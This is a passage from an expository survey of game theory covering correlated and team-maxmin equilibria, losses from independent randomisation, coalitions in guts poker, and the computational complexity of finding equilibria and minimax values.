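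Hart and Schmeidler extended the result to games with infinitely many strategies, including some that have no Nash equilibrium. The extension is harder than the corresponding step for Nash equilibria, because a tiny change in a recommendation can change what it reveals. Stein (2010), in *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria*, illustrates this with a finite game. Two players each choose a, b or c. A player who chooses a or b gets 1 whatever the other does, and a player who chooses c gets 2 if the other also chooses c and 0 otherwise. If the mediator picks (a, a), (a, c), (c, a) and (c, c) equally often, both players obey, since a player who hears a would also average 1 by choosing c. If the mediator replaces (a, c) with (b, c) and (c, a) with (c, b), the payoffs are the same, but a player who hears b knows that the other heard c, and switches to c.

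Farina (2024), in *Computation of exact equilibria*, gives a shorter version of the proof for coarse correlated equilibrium, which Moulin and Vial had introduced in 1978. In this equilibrium, players decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation, and a player who refuses must commit to a fixed action. The adversary therefore chooses a player and an action. The mediator replies by drawing each player's action independently, with probabilities proportional to those the adversary gives to that player's actions. The deviator's action then has the same distribution as the recommended one, so deviating gains nothing.

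### What Nash's theorem adds

The proof does not in general find a Nash equilibrium, even though the mediator's reply in step 5 is a product distribution, because a reply is good only against the mixed strategy it answers. Suppose that in chicken the adversary chooses each change from swerving to driving on with probability 1/8 and each opposite change with probability 3/8. The mediator replies by making each driver swerve with probability 3/4, and the expected payment is 0. But if she always did this, the adversary could always choose driver 1's change from swerving to driving on, and she would lose 3/16 on average. The strategy that guarantees 0 is in general a mixture of replies, and a mixture of product distributions is usually not a product distribution.

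We can describe the difference between the two theorems by who goes first. Step 5 shows that for every mixed strategy of the adversary, some product distribution gets 0. Nash's theorem is equivalent to the claim that a single product distribution gets at least 0 against all of the adversary's strategies. If the product distributions formed a convex set, von Neumann's theorem would let us swap the order. They don't, so the order can matter, as it did in the three-coin game, but Nash's theorem shows that it never matters in Hart and Schmeidler's auxiliary game. The minimax theorem alone yields a correlated equilibrium in every finite game, and Nash's theorem adds that the players can do without a shared signal.

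Correlated equilibrium drops Nash's requirement that players randomize independently, and its conditions are linear inequalities. A game with rational payoffs therefore always has a correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, even Nash's three-man poker game, whose only Nash equilibrium has irrational ones. The linear conditions also make correlated equilibria easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* that when players follow a simple learning rule, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

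In *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, Brandl (2026) asks which rules for selecting solutions of games meet certain requirements. A rule must never recommend an action that another action always beats, and it must treat exact copies of an action alike. A solution it selects in two games must also be a solution of any weighted average of them. Every game must have at least one solution, and limits and mixtures of solutions must also be solutions. Brandl proves that only correlated equilibrium meets all these requirements. Nash equilibrium fails only the requirement on mixtures, because a lottery over two Nash equilibria usually gives the players a shared signal.

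## 1997–2024: how much a team loses by acting independently

Players who can't share a signal may get less than players who can. The loss is easiest to measure for a team, a group of players who all receive the same payoff at every outcome. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies zero-sum games between a team and a single adversary. The team's members can agree on their strategies before the game, but each then randomises alone. In the three-coin game, players 2 and 3 are the team and player 1 is their adversary.

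### The best equilibrium for a team

Suppose a team has k members, who each get u(x₁, …, x_k, y) when they use the mixed strategies x₁, …, x_k and the adversary uses y. The adversary gets −k times this amount, so the payoffs add up to zero. A team-maxmin profile is a set of independent strategies x̄ = (x̄₁, …, x̄_k) that makes each member's worst-case payoff, min_y u(x̄, y), as high as possible. If v is this highest worst-case payoff, the adversary's minimax value is −kv.

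Von Stengel and Koller proved that every team-maxmin profile is part of a Nash equilibrium. This is not obvious, because the adversary needs a strategy that is a best response to the team and also gives no member a reason to switch. In the three-coin game, any strategy of player 1 is a best response when both opponents toss fair coins, but only showing Head with probability 0.5 gives them no reason to switch. If she showed Head with probability 0.6, each opponent would do better by always showing Head.

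Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, gives a proof that closely follows the original:

1. *An auxiliary game.* A manager plays a two-player zero-sum game against the adversary. The manager proposes a new strategy xᵢ for each member, and receives the sum of what a member would get if only member 1 switched, if only member 2 switched, and so on. This sum is F(x, y) = Σᵢ u(xᵢ, x̄₋ᵢ, y), where x̄₋ᵢ stands for the other members' strategies in x̄. Since only one member switches at a time, F is linear in x and in y, and the minimax theorem applies.
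2. *The manager can't guarantee more than kv.* Suppose some proposal x̂ guaranteed kv + d, with d above 0. Let each real member use x̂ᵢ with a small probability ε and x̄ᵢ otherwise. Two or more members then use their new strategies together with a probability of order ε² at most. Apart from terms of that order, the team's payoff against any y is (1 − kε)u(x̄, y) + εF(x̂, y), which is at least (1 − kε)v + ε(kv + d) = v + εd. For small enough ε this is above v, although v is the most the team can guarantee.
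3. *The adversary's strategy.* The manager can guarantee kv by proposing x̄ itself, so the value of the auxiliary game is kv. Let ȳ be an optimal strategy for the adversary in that game. If the manager proposes x̄, the result k·u(x̄, ȳ) is at most kv. Since x̄ guarantees the team v, u(x̄, ȳ) must be exactly v, and ȳ is a best response to x̄. If the manager changes only member i's strategy, the result is (k − 1)v + u(xᵢ, x̄₋ᵢ, ȳ), which is also at most kv. Member i therefore can't get more than v by switching alone, and x̄ and ȳ form an equilibrium.

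The argument uses the minimax theorem but no fixed-point theorem, so it is a separate proof that games of this kind have an equilibrium.

A team-maxmin equilibrium is the best equilibrium for the team. At any equilibrium, the adversary's strategy minimises the team's payoff, so the team gets exactly what its own strategies guarantee, which is at most v. Equivalently, the adversary's lowest equilibrium payoff is her minimax value. In the three-coin game, that value is 3/4. She gets it when everyone mixes evenly, and she gets 1 at the other two equilibria.

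When the opponents' payoffs are not opposed to the player's, there may be no equilibrium that holds the player to the minimax value. In a single round of Fudenberg and Maskin's game, where punishing another player also lowers the punisher's own payoff, each player's minimax value is 0, but the only equilibrium gives each player 1.

Iimura extends the theorem to games with infinitely many strategies by using Sion's theorem in step 1. Every strategy set must be compact and convex. The team's payoff must be bounded, upper semicontinuous in the members' choices and lower semicontinuous in the adversary's. It must also be concave in each member's own choice and convex in the adversary's, but it need not be concave in the members' choices together, which is the condition that fails when members randomise independently. Sion's theorem requires only quasi-concavity, but the proof adds several payoff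 functions, and a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. Iimura leaves open whether quasi-concavity is enough.

### The adversary's part in the betting game

The adversary's strategy in a team-maxmin equilibrium may guarantee her less than another strategy would. In Hansen and colleagues' game with the golden ratio, player 1, the adversary, bets that players 2 and 3 both show Heads, that player 2 shows Tails, or that player 3 shows Tails. The team's best independent strategies, in which each member shows Heads with probability 0.618, limit her expected payoff to about 0.382.

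All three bets do equally well against the team's independent strategies, but player 1 must choose among them with particular probabilities to give the team no reason to change strategies. Suppose she bets on two Heads with probability a and on each of the other two statements with probability b. If player 2 changes from Tail to Head, she loses b on average from her bet on his Tail and gains 0.618a from her bet on two Heads. He is indifferent only if b = 0.618a. Since a + 2b = 1, a is 1/√5, about 0.447, and b is about 0.276.

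If only one of players 2 and 3 changes strategy, player 1 still gets 0.382 on average. But if one always shows Head and the other always shows Tail, she wins only when she has bet on that player's Tail, which happens with probability 0.276. Her equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees neither the equilibrium payoff nor her maximin value of 1/3.

### The price of acting independently

In *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2017), Basilico, Celli and colleagues measure a team's loss by dividing the payoff it can guarantee with a shared signal by the payoff it can guarantee without one. They call this ratio the price of uncorrelation. They scale the team's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, because adding a constant to every payoff would change the ratio.

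The ratio is largest in a game that generalises the three coins. Each of the k members and the adversary chooses one of m actions, and the team gets 1 if the adversary and all the members choose the same action and 0 otherwise. With a shared signal, the members can agree on a random action and match the adversary with probability 1/m. If they randomise independently, the adversary can choose the action on which they are least likely to agree. Each member's m probabilities add up to 1, so their product is at most (1/m)ᵐ. The probability that the whole team chooses a given action is the product of the members' probabilities for that action. The product of these team probabilities over all m actions is therefore at most (1/m)ᵏᵐ, so at least one of them is at most 1/mᵏ. The members can achieve 1/mᵏ by each choosing every action with probability 1/m, so the ratio is m^(k−1), or m^(n−2) if n counts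 the adversary too.

A signal that only some members share recovers part of the loss. In *Dicey Games* (2026), three players try to match an adversary's penny. They succeed with probability 1/8 if each has a separate die, 1/4 if two of them share one, and 1/2 if all three do. Two members who share a die act like a single player, so the team is effectively one player smaller.

No game has a ratio above m^(k−1). To prove this, take the team's best shared plan. Let member 1 choose each action as often as he does in the plan, and let every other member choose equally often among the actions that the plan sometimes gives him, all independently. If the plan gives a joint action probability p, member 1 plays his part in it with probability at least p, and each other member plays his with probability at least 1/m. The joint action therefore has probability at least p/m^(k−1). Since no payoff is negative,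 the team keeps at least 1/m^(k−1) of its guaranteed payoff.

Some games come close to the limit even though their actions are not symmetric. Suppose two team members and the adversary each choose A or B. The team gets 1 if all three choose A, 2 if all three choose B, and 0 otherwise. With a shared signal, the two members can both choose A with probability 2/3 and both choose B with probability 1/3, which guarantees 2/3. Without one, their best strategy is for each to choose A with probability 2 − √2, about 0.586, which guarantees 6 − 4√2, about 0.343. The ratio of the two guarantees is about 1.94, and the limit for a game of this size is 2. Basilico and colleagues obtained this game by correcting an example of Hansen and colleagues, who had given the payoffs to the single player. In that version, the other two could hold her to 0 by choosing different actions.

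Members who also don't plan together can do much worse. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the team in the three-coin game gets 1/4 at the team-maxmin equilibrium but 0 at the equilibria where the coins never match, so the ratio of its best to its worst equilibrium payoff has no upper limit.

Typical losses may be much smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games for each of many sizes, with up to 150 actions per player. Finding a team's best independent strategies is hard in general, so in the larger games they used the best that an optimisation program found in an hour. The average ratio for two members and an adversary settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, and it stayed close to 1 even with four members. These figures overstate the loss if the program missed better independent strategies. The simple recipe from the proof also did well, earning more than 80%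 of what the program's strategies earned with two members.

Random payoffs, however, leave little room for a high ratio. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a team in a large game gets about 1/2 just by choosing each action with equal probability, and it can never get more than 1. Coordination games leave more room, since almost every outcome of the matching game gives the team nothing. Most of the more structured games that Basilico and colleagues tested gave results similar to the random ones. The exception was a model of firms competing on price, in which a shared signal seemed to become more important as the number of actions grew.

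### Two teams

If both sides are teams, each is at a disadvantage when it has to go first. Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, consider teams A and B with k members each. At every outcome, each member of B gets the same payoff and each member of A gets minus that payoff. Schulman and Vazirani were interested partly in competing firms and partly in a model of evolution that treats a species as a team whose genes vary independently.

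The duality gap is the difference between team B's payoff when A has to reveal its independent mixed strategies first and its payoff when B does. Schulman and Vazirani divide the difference by the largest payoff in absolute value, which is the same as scaling the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 2. If each player has two actions, the largest possible gap is

2(1 − 2^(1−k))

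This is 0 when k = 1, as von Neumann's theorem requires. It is 1 for teams of two, 1.5 for teams of three and 1.875 for teams of five.

A simple game reaches this limit. Each player shows heads or tails. If only one team's players all show the same side, that team wins 1. If both teams are unanimous, A wins when their sides match and B wins when they differ. If neither is unanimous, nobody wins.

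Suppose A goes first, and its members show Head with probabilities p₁, …, p_k. Team B can reply with all Heads, which loses only if A also shows all Heads, or with all Tails, which loses only if A shows all Tails. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the product of the probabilities of these two events is at most 1/4ᵏ, so at least one of them is at most 1/2ᵏ. B can therefore get at least 1 − 2/2ᵏ. A can hold B to this amount by having each member toss a fair coin. By the same argument, B gets −(1 − 2/2ᵏ) if it goes first, so it gets 2(1 − 2^(1−k)) more by going second. With shared signals, the teams could play matching pennies as if they were two players, and the value would be 0.

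The recipe that limits the loss from acting independently also shows that no game has a larger gap. Let V be B's payoff when both teams have shared signals. If A has to go first without a shared signal, its members can still play every joint action with at least s = 1/m^(k−1) times its probability in their best shared plan. B gets at most 1 from the remaining probability, so its payoff is at most sV + (1 − s), which is (1 − V)(1 − s) above V. In the same way, B loses at most (1 + V)(1 − s) by going first without a signal. The gap is therefore at most 2(1 − s), which matches the formula above when m = 2.

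The members can't simply copy their own parts of the shared plan. Suppose two members plan to both show Head with probability 1/100 and both show Tail otherwise. If each independently shows Head with probability 1/100, they both show it only once in 10,000 rounds on average. That is 100 times less often than planned, and this factor grows without limit as Head becomes rarer in the plan. Schulman and Vazirani instead raise the probabilities of rare actions. In this example each member shows Head with probability at least 0.07, so both do so at least once in 200 rounds on average, half as often as in the plan.

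With more than two actions per player, the recipe still limits the gap to 2(1 − m^(1−k)), but Schulman and Vazirani don't show that any game reaches this limit. They prove that some games have a gap of at least 2(1 − m^(−(1−o(1))k)), where o(1) tends to 0 as the teams grow. To construct these games, they pick a fixed number of joint actions at random and let a team that plays one of them beat a team that doesn't. The chosen joint actions beat one another as in an enlarged rock-paper-scissors, with some other one beating every member of any small group. A team that randomises independently can give much probability to only a few of the chosen joint actions, and the other team can reply with one that beats all of those.

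The order in which individual members reveal their strategies can matter as much as which team goes first. In the coin game, if two members of A go first, either the chance that both show Head or the chance that both show Tail is at most 1/4. B can then get at least 1/2 by choosing the right side, however many players there are and in whatever order the rest reveal their strategies. If two members of B go first, B gets at most −1/2. Schulman and Vazirani also report that in some games the total gap stays large as the teams grow, but swapping two neighbours in the order changes the result only by order 1/k.

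### Coalitions in symmetric games

In many games with several players, such as poker, there are no fixed teams, but some of the players may join forces against another. Buck and colleagues study three-player zero-sum games that treat all players alike. Such a game has a symmetric equilibrium, which must pay everyone 0. The table compares this with what players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 to as a coalition:

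| Game | Symmetric equilibrium | Independent coalition | Coordinated coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd man out, two options | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Odd man out, three options | 0 | 0 | −4/3 |
| Odd man in, two options | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Odd man in, three options | 0 | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Guts poker, one round | 0 | 0 | −0.0056 |

As before, the odd player pays the other two in odd man out and collects from them in odd man in. Nobody pays if all three choices differ.

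In odd man out, independent opponents cannot guarantee themselves an average gain, however many options there are. Let yⱼ and zⱼ be the probabilities with which they choose option j, and let S be the probability that they choose the same option. If player 1 chooses j, she gets yⱼ + zⱼ − 2S on average. Let M be the largest of the sums yⱼ + zⱼ. Each product yⱼzⱼ is at most (yⱼ + zⱼ)²/4, which is at most M(yⱼ + zⱼ)/4. The sums yⱼ + zⱼ add up to 2, so S is at most M/2. Player 1 can therefore choose the option with the largest sum and get M − 2S, which is never negative. Independent opponents can match often only if they choose some option often, and player 1 can then choose it too. Opponents with a shared signal can match every time while choosing each of m options equally often, so they make player 1 the odd one out with probability 1 − 1/m. Her average loss is then 2(1 − 1/m), which approaches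 2 as the number of options grows.

With two options per player, the symmetric games fall into three groups. If the odd player always pays, the opponents gain by coordinating but not by acting independently, even if the payment depends on which side the odd player chose. If the odd player always collects, the opponents can show different sides, so they need no randomness and a shared signal does not help. If the odd player pays on one side and collects on the other, player 1 can secure 0 by always choosing the side where the odd player collects. The independent value can lie strictly between 0 and the coordinated value only if there are at least three options.

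Odd man in with three options is such a case. In the coalition's best independent strategy, one opponent plays rock and the other mixes paper and scissors evenly. If player 1 also mixes paper and scissors evenly, the result is an equilibrium in which the opponent who plays rock wins 1, and his partner and player 1 each lose 1/2. The partner would be better off at the symmetric equilibrium, so he has a reason to join the coalition only if the two share their winnings.

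The opponents may also miss this strategy if they search for it by gradual improvement. Suppose one of them chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, while the other chooses rock with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3. Player 1 then loses 4/9 on average whatever she chooses. Buck and colleagues show that no small change in these strategies, even by both opponents at once, makes her lose more. Opponents with a shared signal can't get stuck in this way, because her best payoff is then a convex function of their joint distribution, and every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum.

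### Guts poker

In guts poker, all players put one unit into a pot, look at their hands, and simultaneously declare whether they hold or drop. If exactly one player holds, that player takes the pot and the game ends. If several hold, the best hand takes the pot and each of the other holders pays in an amount that matches the pot, so the stakes may grow. The players then receive new hands. In *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Guts Poker*, Castronova, Chen and Zumbrun (2023) replaced the cards with random numbers between 0 and 1. Each player then needs only a threshold and holds with any hand above it.

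With three players, the threshold at the symmetric equilibrium is 1/√2, about 0.707, so a player holds with the best 29% of hands. A hand exactly at the threshold beats both opponents' hands with probability 1/2. Castronova and colleagues proved that a player who uses this threshold doesn't lose on average against two opponents who use the same threshold as each other, but that a coalition of two players with a shared signal can always make the third player lose.

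They left open whether independent opponents can do so too. Buck and colleagues proved that they can't, at least with three players. They studied a single round, since a coordinated coalition can make player 1 lose in the full game exactly when it can in one round. Player 1's average payoff is a convex function of each opponent's threshold when the other thresholds are fixed. An opponent who picks his threshold at random would therefore hurt her at least as much by always using its average value. That leaves only pairs of fixed thresholds to check, and against each pair player 1 has a reply that earns at least 0.

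The payoff is not convex in the two thresholds together, so a shared signal can help the coalition. Player 1 can best protect herself against a coordinated coalition by lowering her threshold to about 0.644, which limits her average loss to 0.0056 units per round. The coalition's best plan is for both members to use a threshold of about 0.676 roughly 88% of the time. The rest of the time, one member holds with every hand and the other only with hands above 0.864.

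A loss of 0.0056 is small compared with the stake of one unit, but player 1 can lose much more if she keeps to the equilibrium threshold. If one opponent holds with every hand and the other only with hands above 0.913, she loses about 0.107 units per round. If she knew their thresholds, she could lower her own to about 0.365 and win 0.213 units per round.

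## 1951–2026: computing and learning minimax strategies and equilibria

Both theorems establish that certain strategies exist, but not how long it takes to find them. Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the length of the input, which here is the table of payoffs. By this standard, optimal strategies in two-player zero-sum games are easy to find. Equilibria of other games are probably hard to find, and so is a player's minimax value against several independent opponents.

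### Solving zero-sum games

Optimal strategies solve a pair of linear programs, and Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves any linear program in polynomial time. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the method is only weakly polynomial, because the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, that number depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Hansen and colleagues listed a strongly polynomial algorithm for two-player games as an open problem. OpenAI solved it in November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of operations needed to solve a game is therefore bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of rows and columns, however many digits the payoffs have.

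OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns Dantzig's simplex method for linear programs. The textbook method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the set of feasible solutions. For some such sets, the shortest route between two corners is longer than any polynomial limit, so a method that follows only the edges can't always finish in polynomial time. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because the known examples are astronomically large and working versions of the simplex method shift the constraints slightly.

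In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information. In these games, two players and chance move a marker between positions, and both players see every move. The usual linear programs do not help because a pure strategy specifies a move at every position, so the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of positions.

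### Following a path to an equilibrium

NP-completeness concerns yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "Does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions exist because of the parity argument behind Brouwer's theorem.

Let f be a continuous map from a triangle to itself, with each point described by three non-negative coordinates that add up to 1. The triangle is divided into many small ones. Lyu and Li labelled grid points with a coordinate that f does not lower, but here each corner of a small triangle is labelled with a positive coordinate that f does not raise. Such a coordinate exists because the coordinates add up to 1 both before and after f is applied. The large triangle's corners then have the labels 1, 2 and 3, and the side between corners 1 and 2 has only the labels 1 and 2.

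We call a small edge with the labels 1 and 2 a door. Along the side from corner 1 to corner 2, the label changes an odd number of times, so this side has an odd number of doors. The other two sides have none. A small triangle with all three labels has one door, and any other small triangle has two or none. If we enter through a door on the 1–2 side and leave each triangle through its other door, if it has one, we never return to a triangle we have visited. The walk ends either outside, through another door on the same side, or in a triangle with all three labels. Each walk that ends outside uses two of the side's doors, and the side has an odd number of them, so at least one walk ends inside.

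In the final triangle, f fails to raise coordinate 1 at one corner, coordinate 2 at another and coordinate 3 at the third. If the triangle is tiny, f can hardly raise any coordinate there, so it hardly moves the points. The same argument works in higher dimensions. Applying it to Nash's map T gives strategies from which no player can gain much by switching.

The class PPAD is defined by a problem about paths called End-of-the-Line. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) defines this problem on 2ᴺ points, with two circuits that compute a point's successor and predecessor. One known point has a successor but no predecessor, and the task is to find another end of a line. We could follow the line from the known point, but if N is 100 it may contain more than 10³⁰ points. A problem belongs to PPAD if we can translate it into End-of-the-Line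 in polynomial time, and it is PPAD-complete if we can also translate End-of-the-Line into it.

In 1964, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson found an algorithm for two-player games that follows such a path directly. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) describes the algorithm's graph, which consists of separate paths and cycles in a game without coincidental ties. The ends of the paths are the equilibria and one artificial starting point, so the number of equilibria is odd. Matching pennies has one, and the drivers' game and chicken have three each.

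Every path has a direction, and each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, depending on which end of a path it occupies. In the drivers' game, the two equilibria in which the drivers keep to the same side have index +1, and the equilibrium in which they toss coins has index −1. Finding an equilibrium of index +1 is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of either index. It is complete for PPADS, a class in which only the far end of a line counts as a solution.

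### Building a hard game

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that, for games with four players, it is PPAD-complete to find an approximate equilibrium, in which each player could gain at most a tiny specified amount by switching strategies. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players in 2006. Both proofs represent numbers as probabilities and use the players' incentives to do arithmetic on them.

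Suppose player X says yes with probability x. To make player V say yes with the same probability, we add a player W, who bets on either X or V and wins 1 if that player says yes. V wins 1 by saying yes when W bets on X, or by saying no when W bets on V. Let v be the probability that V says yes. If v were above x, W would always bet on V, so V would always say no and v would be 0. If v were below x, W would always bet on X, so V would always say yes and v would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so v = x in every equilibrium. If W's first option is instead to place two bets, one on X and one on a player Y who says yes with probability y, then v becomes x + y, capped at 1.

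Similar groups of players can subtract, multiply by a constant and compare numbers. Enough of these groups can together compute a continuous function that encodes an End-of-the-Line problem, with the function's output fed back in as its input. In equilibrium the output must equal the input, so the numbers form a fixed point, which reveals the end of a line. As in the network games of Cai and colleagues, each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs against individual opponents. Linear programming can solve those games because all the payoffs add up to zero. Here they don't, because W gains from X's answer and X loses nothing.

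We can reduce the game to two players by having one agent represent all the players like X and V and the other represent all the bettors. Each agent picks a client and chooses that client's action. The agents also play a side game for much higher stakes, in which one wants their clients' numbers to match and the other wants them to differ. This forces each agent to pick all clients about equally often. Because the side game is zero-sum, the resulting two-player game is a zero-sum game with small changes to its payoffs, and these changes make an equilibrium hard to compute.

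How hard it is to find an approximate equilibrium depends on the precision required. In a two-player game with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a simple method starts with any row i, finds the column player's best reply j, and then finds the row player's best reply k to j. If the row player mixes i and k equally and the column player plays j, neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching. Later algorithms reduce the 1/2 to about 1/3. For any fixed limit on this gain, such as 0.01, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found an algorithm that takes about n^(log n) steps for n strategies, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that if the limit has to shrink like a power of 1/n, the problem is PPAD-complete again.

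Approximate equilibria can be harder to find in games with many players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which every pure strategy a player uses must be almost a best response. Finding such an equilibrium can be PPAD-hard for every fixed limit below 1 on how far a strategy's payoff may fall short of a best response's, even if each player has two strategies and all payoffs are 0 or 1.

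A PPAD-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm only if every PPAD problem has one, which would be the case if P equals NP. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. A proof that P and NP differ would still leave open whether PPAD problems are hard.

### Exact equilibria with three players

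In a two-player game, once we know which pure strategies each player uses, the conditions for an equilibrium are linear, so a game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. With three players, the conditions contain products of unknown probabilities, so an exact equilibrium may have irrational probabilities, as in Nash's three-man poker game.

In 2007, Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined FIXP, the class of problems that require finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Nash's map T uses only these operations, so finding an exact equilibrium belongs to FIXP. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that it is FIXP-complete for games with three or more players.

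Etessami and Yannakakis also separated two meanings of an approximate equilibrium. If a player gets 1 from strategy a and 0.999 from strategy b whatever the others do, she loses only 0.001 by always playing b, but her only equilibrium strategy is always to play a. Finding strategies from which nobody can gain much by switching alone is a PPAD problem. With three players, finding strategies close to those of an actual equilibrium is harder. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number, and no polynomial-time algorithm for that was known when they wrote.

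### The minimax value against several opponents

A player's maximin value is easy to compute for any number of opponents, because we can treat the opponents as one player and solve a linear program. But Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that computing the minimax value is NP-hard when the opponents must randomise independently. This holds even with only two opponents and an allowed error of 3/n², where n is the number of strategies per player. Their proof turns the problem of colouring a network with three colours into a game.

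Hansen and colleagues used a related game, based on the problem of finding k people in a network who all know one another. Players 2 and 3 each name a number from 1 to k and a person. Player 1 picks one opponent and guesses the number he named. She gets 1 if she is right. She also gets 1 if the opponents contradict each other by naming

- the same number but different people,
- different numbers but the same person, or
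- two people who don't know each other.

Otherwise she gets 0.

If the network contains k people who all know one another, the opponents can agree in advance on a numbering of them. Each opponent then picks a number at random and names the person who has it. They never contradict each other, so player 1 wins only by guessing correctly, with probability 1/k. She can always get 1/k by guessing at random, so her minimax value is 1/k.

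If there is no such group, her minimax value is at least 1/k + 1/(4k²). To see why, suppose the opponents could hold her payoff below this value.

1. No opponent can name any number with a probability as high as 1/k + 1/(4k²), because she could guess it. Every number therefore has a probability above 3/(4k).
2. Fix how often the opponents name each number. They contradict each other least often if each always names the same person with a given number, because the probability of a contradiction is linear in each opponent's choice of people.
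3. If no pair of numbers led to a contradiction, both opponents would have the same list of k people, who would all know one another. So some pair does, and it occurs with probability at least 9/(16k²).
4. Player 1 can guess player 2's number at random. She is right with probability 1/k, and in the remaining cases she wins whenever there is a contradiction. For k of at least 2 this gives her at least 1/k + 9/(32k²), which is more than 1/k + 1/(4k²).

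An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would decide whether such a group exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

Hansen and colleagues also showed that the problem remains hard when larger errors are allowed. Copying every strategy many times increases n without changing the minimax value, so the same error becomes large relative to 1/n. Approximating the value to within 1/n^ε is therefore NP-hard for every constant ε above 0, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1.

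Hansen and colleagues gave an algorithm that takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps for a fixed error ε. If we fix player 3's strategy, players 1 and 2 face a two-player zero-sum game. In such a game, each player has a nearly optimal strategy that draws evenly from a list of about (ln n)/(2ε²) pure strategies, possibly with repeats. We can replace player 2's strategy with one of these, and then player 3's, so it is enough to check every pair of short lists. Hansen and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for a fixed error.

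The problem is also easier if player 1 has only k pure strategies, because each opponent then needs to use at most k of their own. This gives an algorithm with about nᵏ steps for 0/1 payoffs. Hansen and colleagues called it essentially optimal, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that certain problems, including 3-SAT, need exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the hypothesis is false, so a much faster algorithm may exist, though the proof does not provide one. The NP-hardness results do not rely on the hypothesis.

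These results affect the folk theorem, because players who enforce an agreement by threats must compute the punishments. Two players can do this by solving a linear program. Borgs and colleagues showed that finding any equilibrium of an infinitely repeated three-player game is as hard as finding one in a two-player game played once.

### Fictitious play

Players may also reach a solution by adjusting their strategies as they play. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the payoff that each player's frequencies guarantee converges to the value of the game.

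The reason is easiest to see if the players adjust continuously. Let a and b be their payoff functions, x and y their average strategies up to time t, x̂ a best response to y, and ŷ a best response to x. Add up what the best responses earn:

G = a(x̂, y) + b(x, ŷ)

In the next moment y moves towards ŷ, and x towards x̂, at a speed proportional to 1/t. The payoff a(x̂, y) therefore changes at the rate [a(x̂, ŷ) − a(x̂, y)]/t, and the other payoff in the same way, so

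dG/dt = [a(x̂, ŷ) + b(x̂, ŷ) − G]/t

In a zero-sum game, a + b is always 0, so G shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In such a game, G is the most the row player could get against y minus the least the column player could hold her to against x. When G reaches 0, both averages are optimal.

In 1964 Shapley gave a game in which this fails. Both players choose 1, 2 or 3. The row player gets 1 if the numbers match. The column player gets 1 if his number follows the row player's, with 1 following 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3, and each gets 1/3 on average.

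If they start with (1, 1), the column player soon switches to 2, the row player follows, and play cycles through (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1) before returning to the start. At each of these outcomes exactly one player gets 1, so a + b is 1 and the equation drives G towards 1. G is 2/3 at the equilibrium, so the frequencies can't converge to the equilibrium. Each run of the same outcome lasts longer than the one before, and the frequencies keep circling.

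### Rules that cannot always reach equilibrium

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that other learning rules, like fictitious play, can fail to reach equilibrium. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, they call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. They consider smooth uncoupled rules in which each player's next move depends only on everyone's current mixed strategies. No such rule leads to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium.

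Suppose three players each show a coin, and player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins. If player 2 shows heads exactly half the time, all of player 1's mixtures do equally well. She must then keep her current mixture, because the other two may have payoffs that make the current strategies the only equilibrium, and her rule can't depend on those payoffs.

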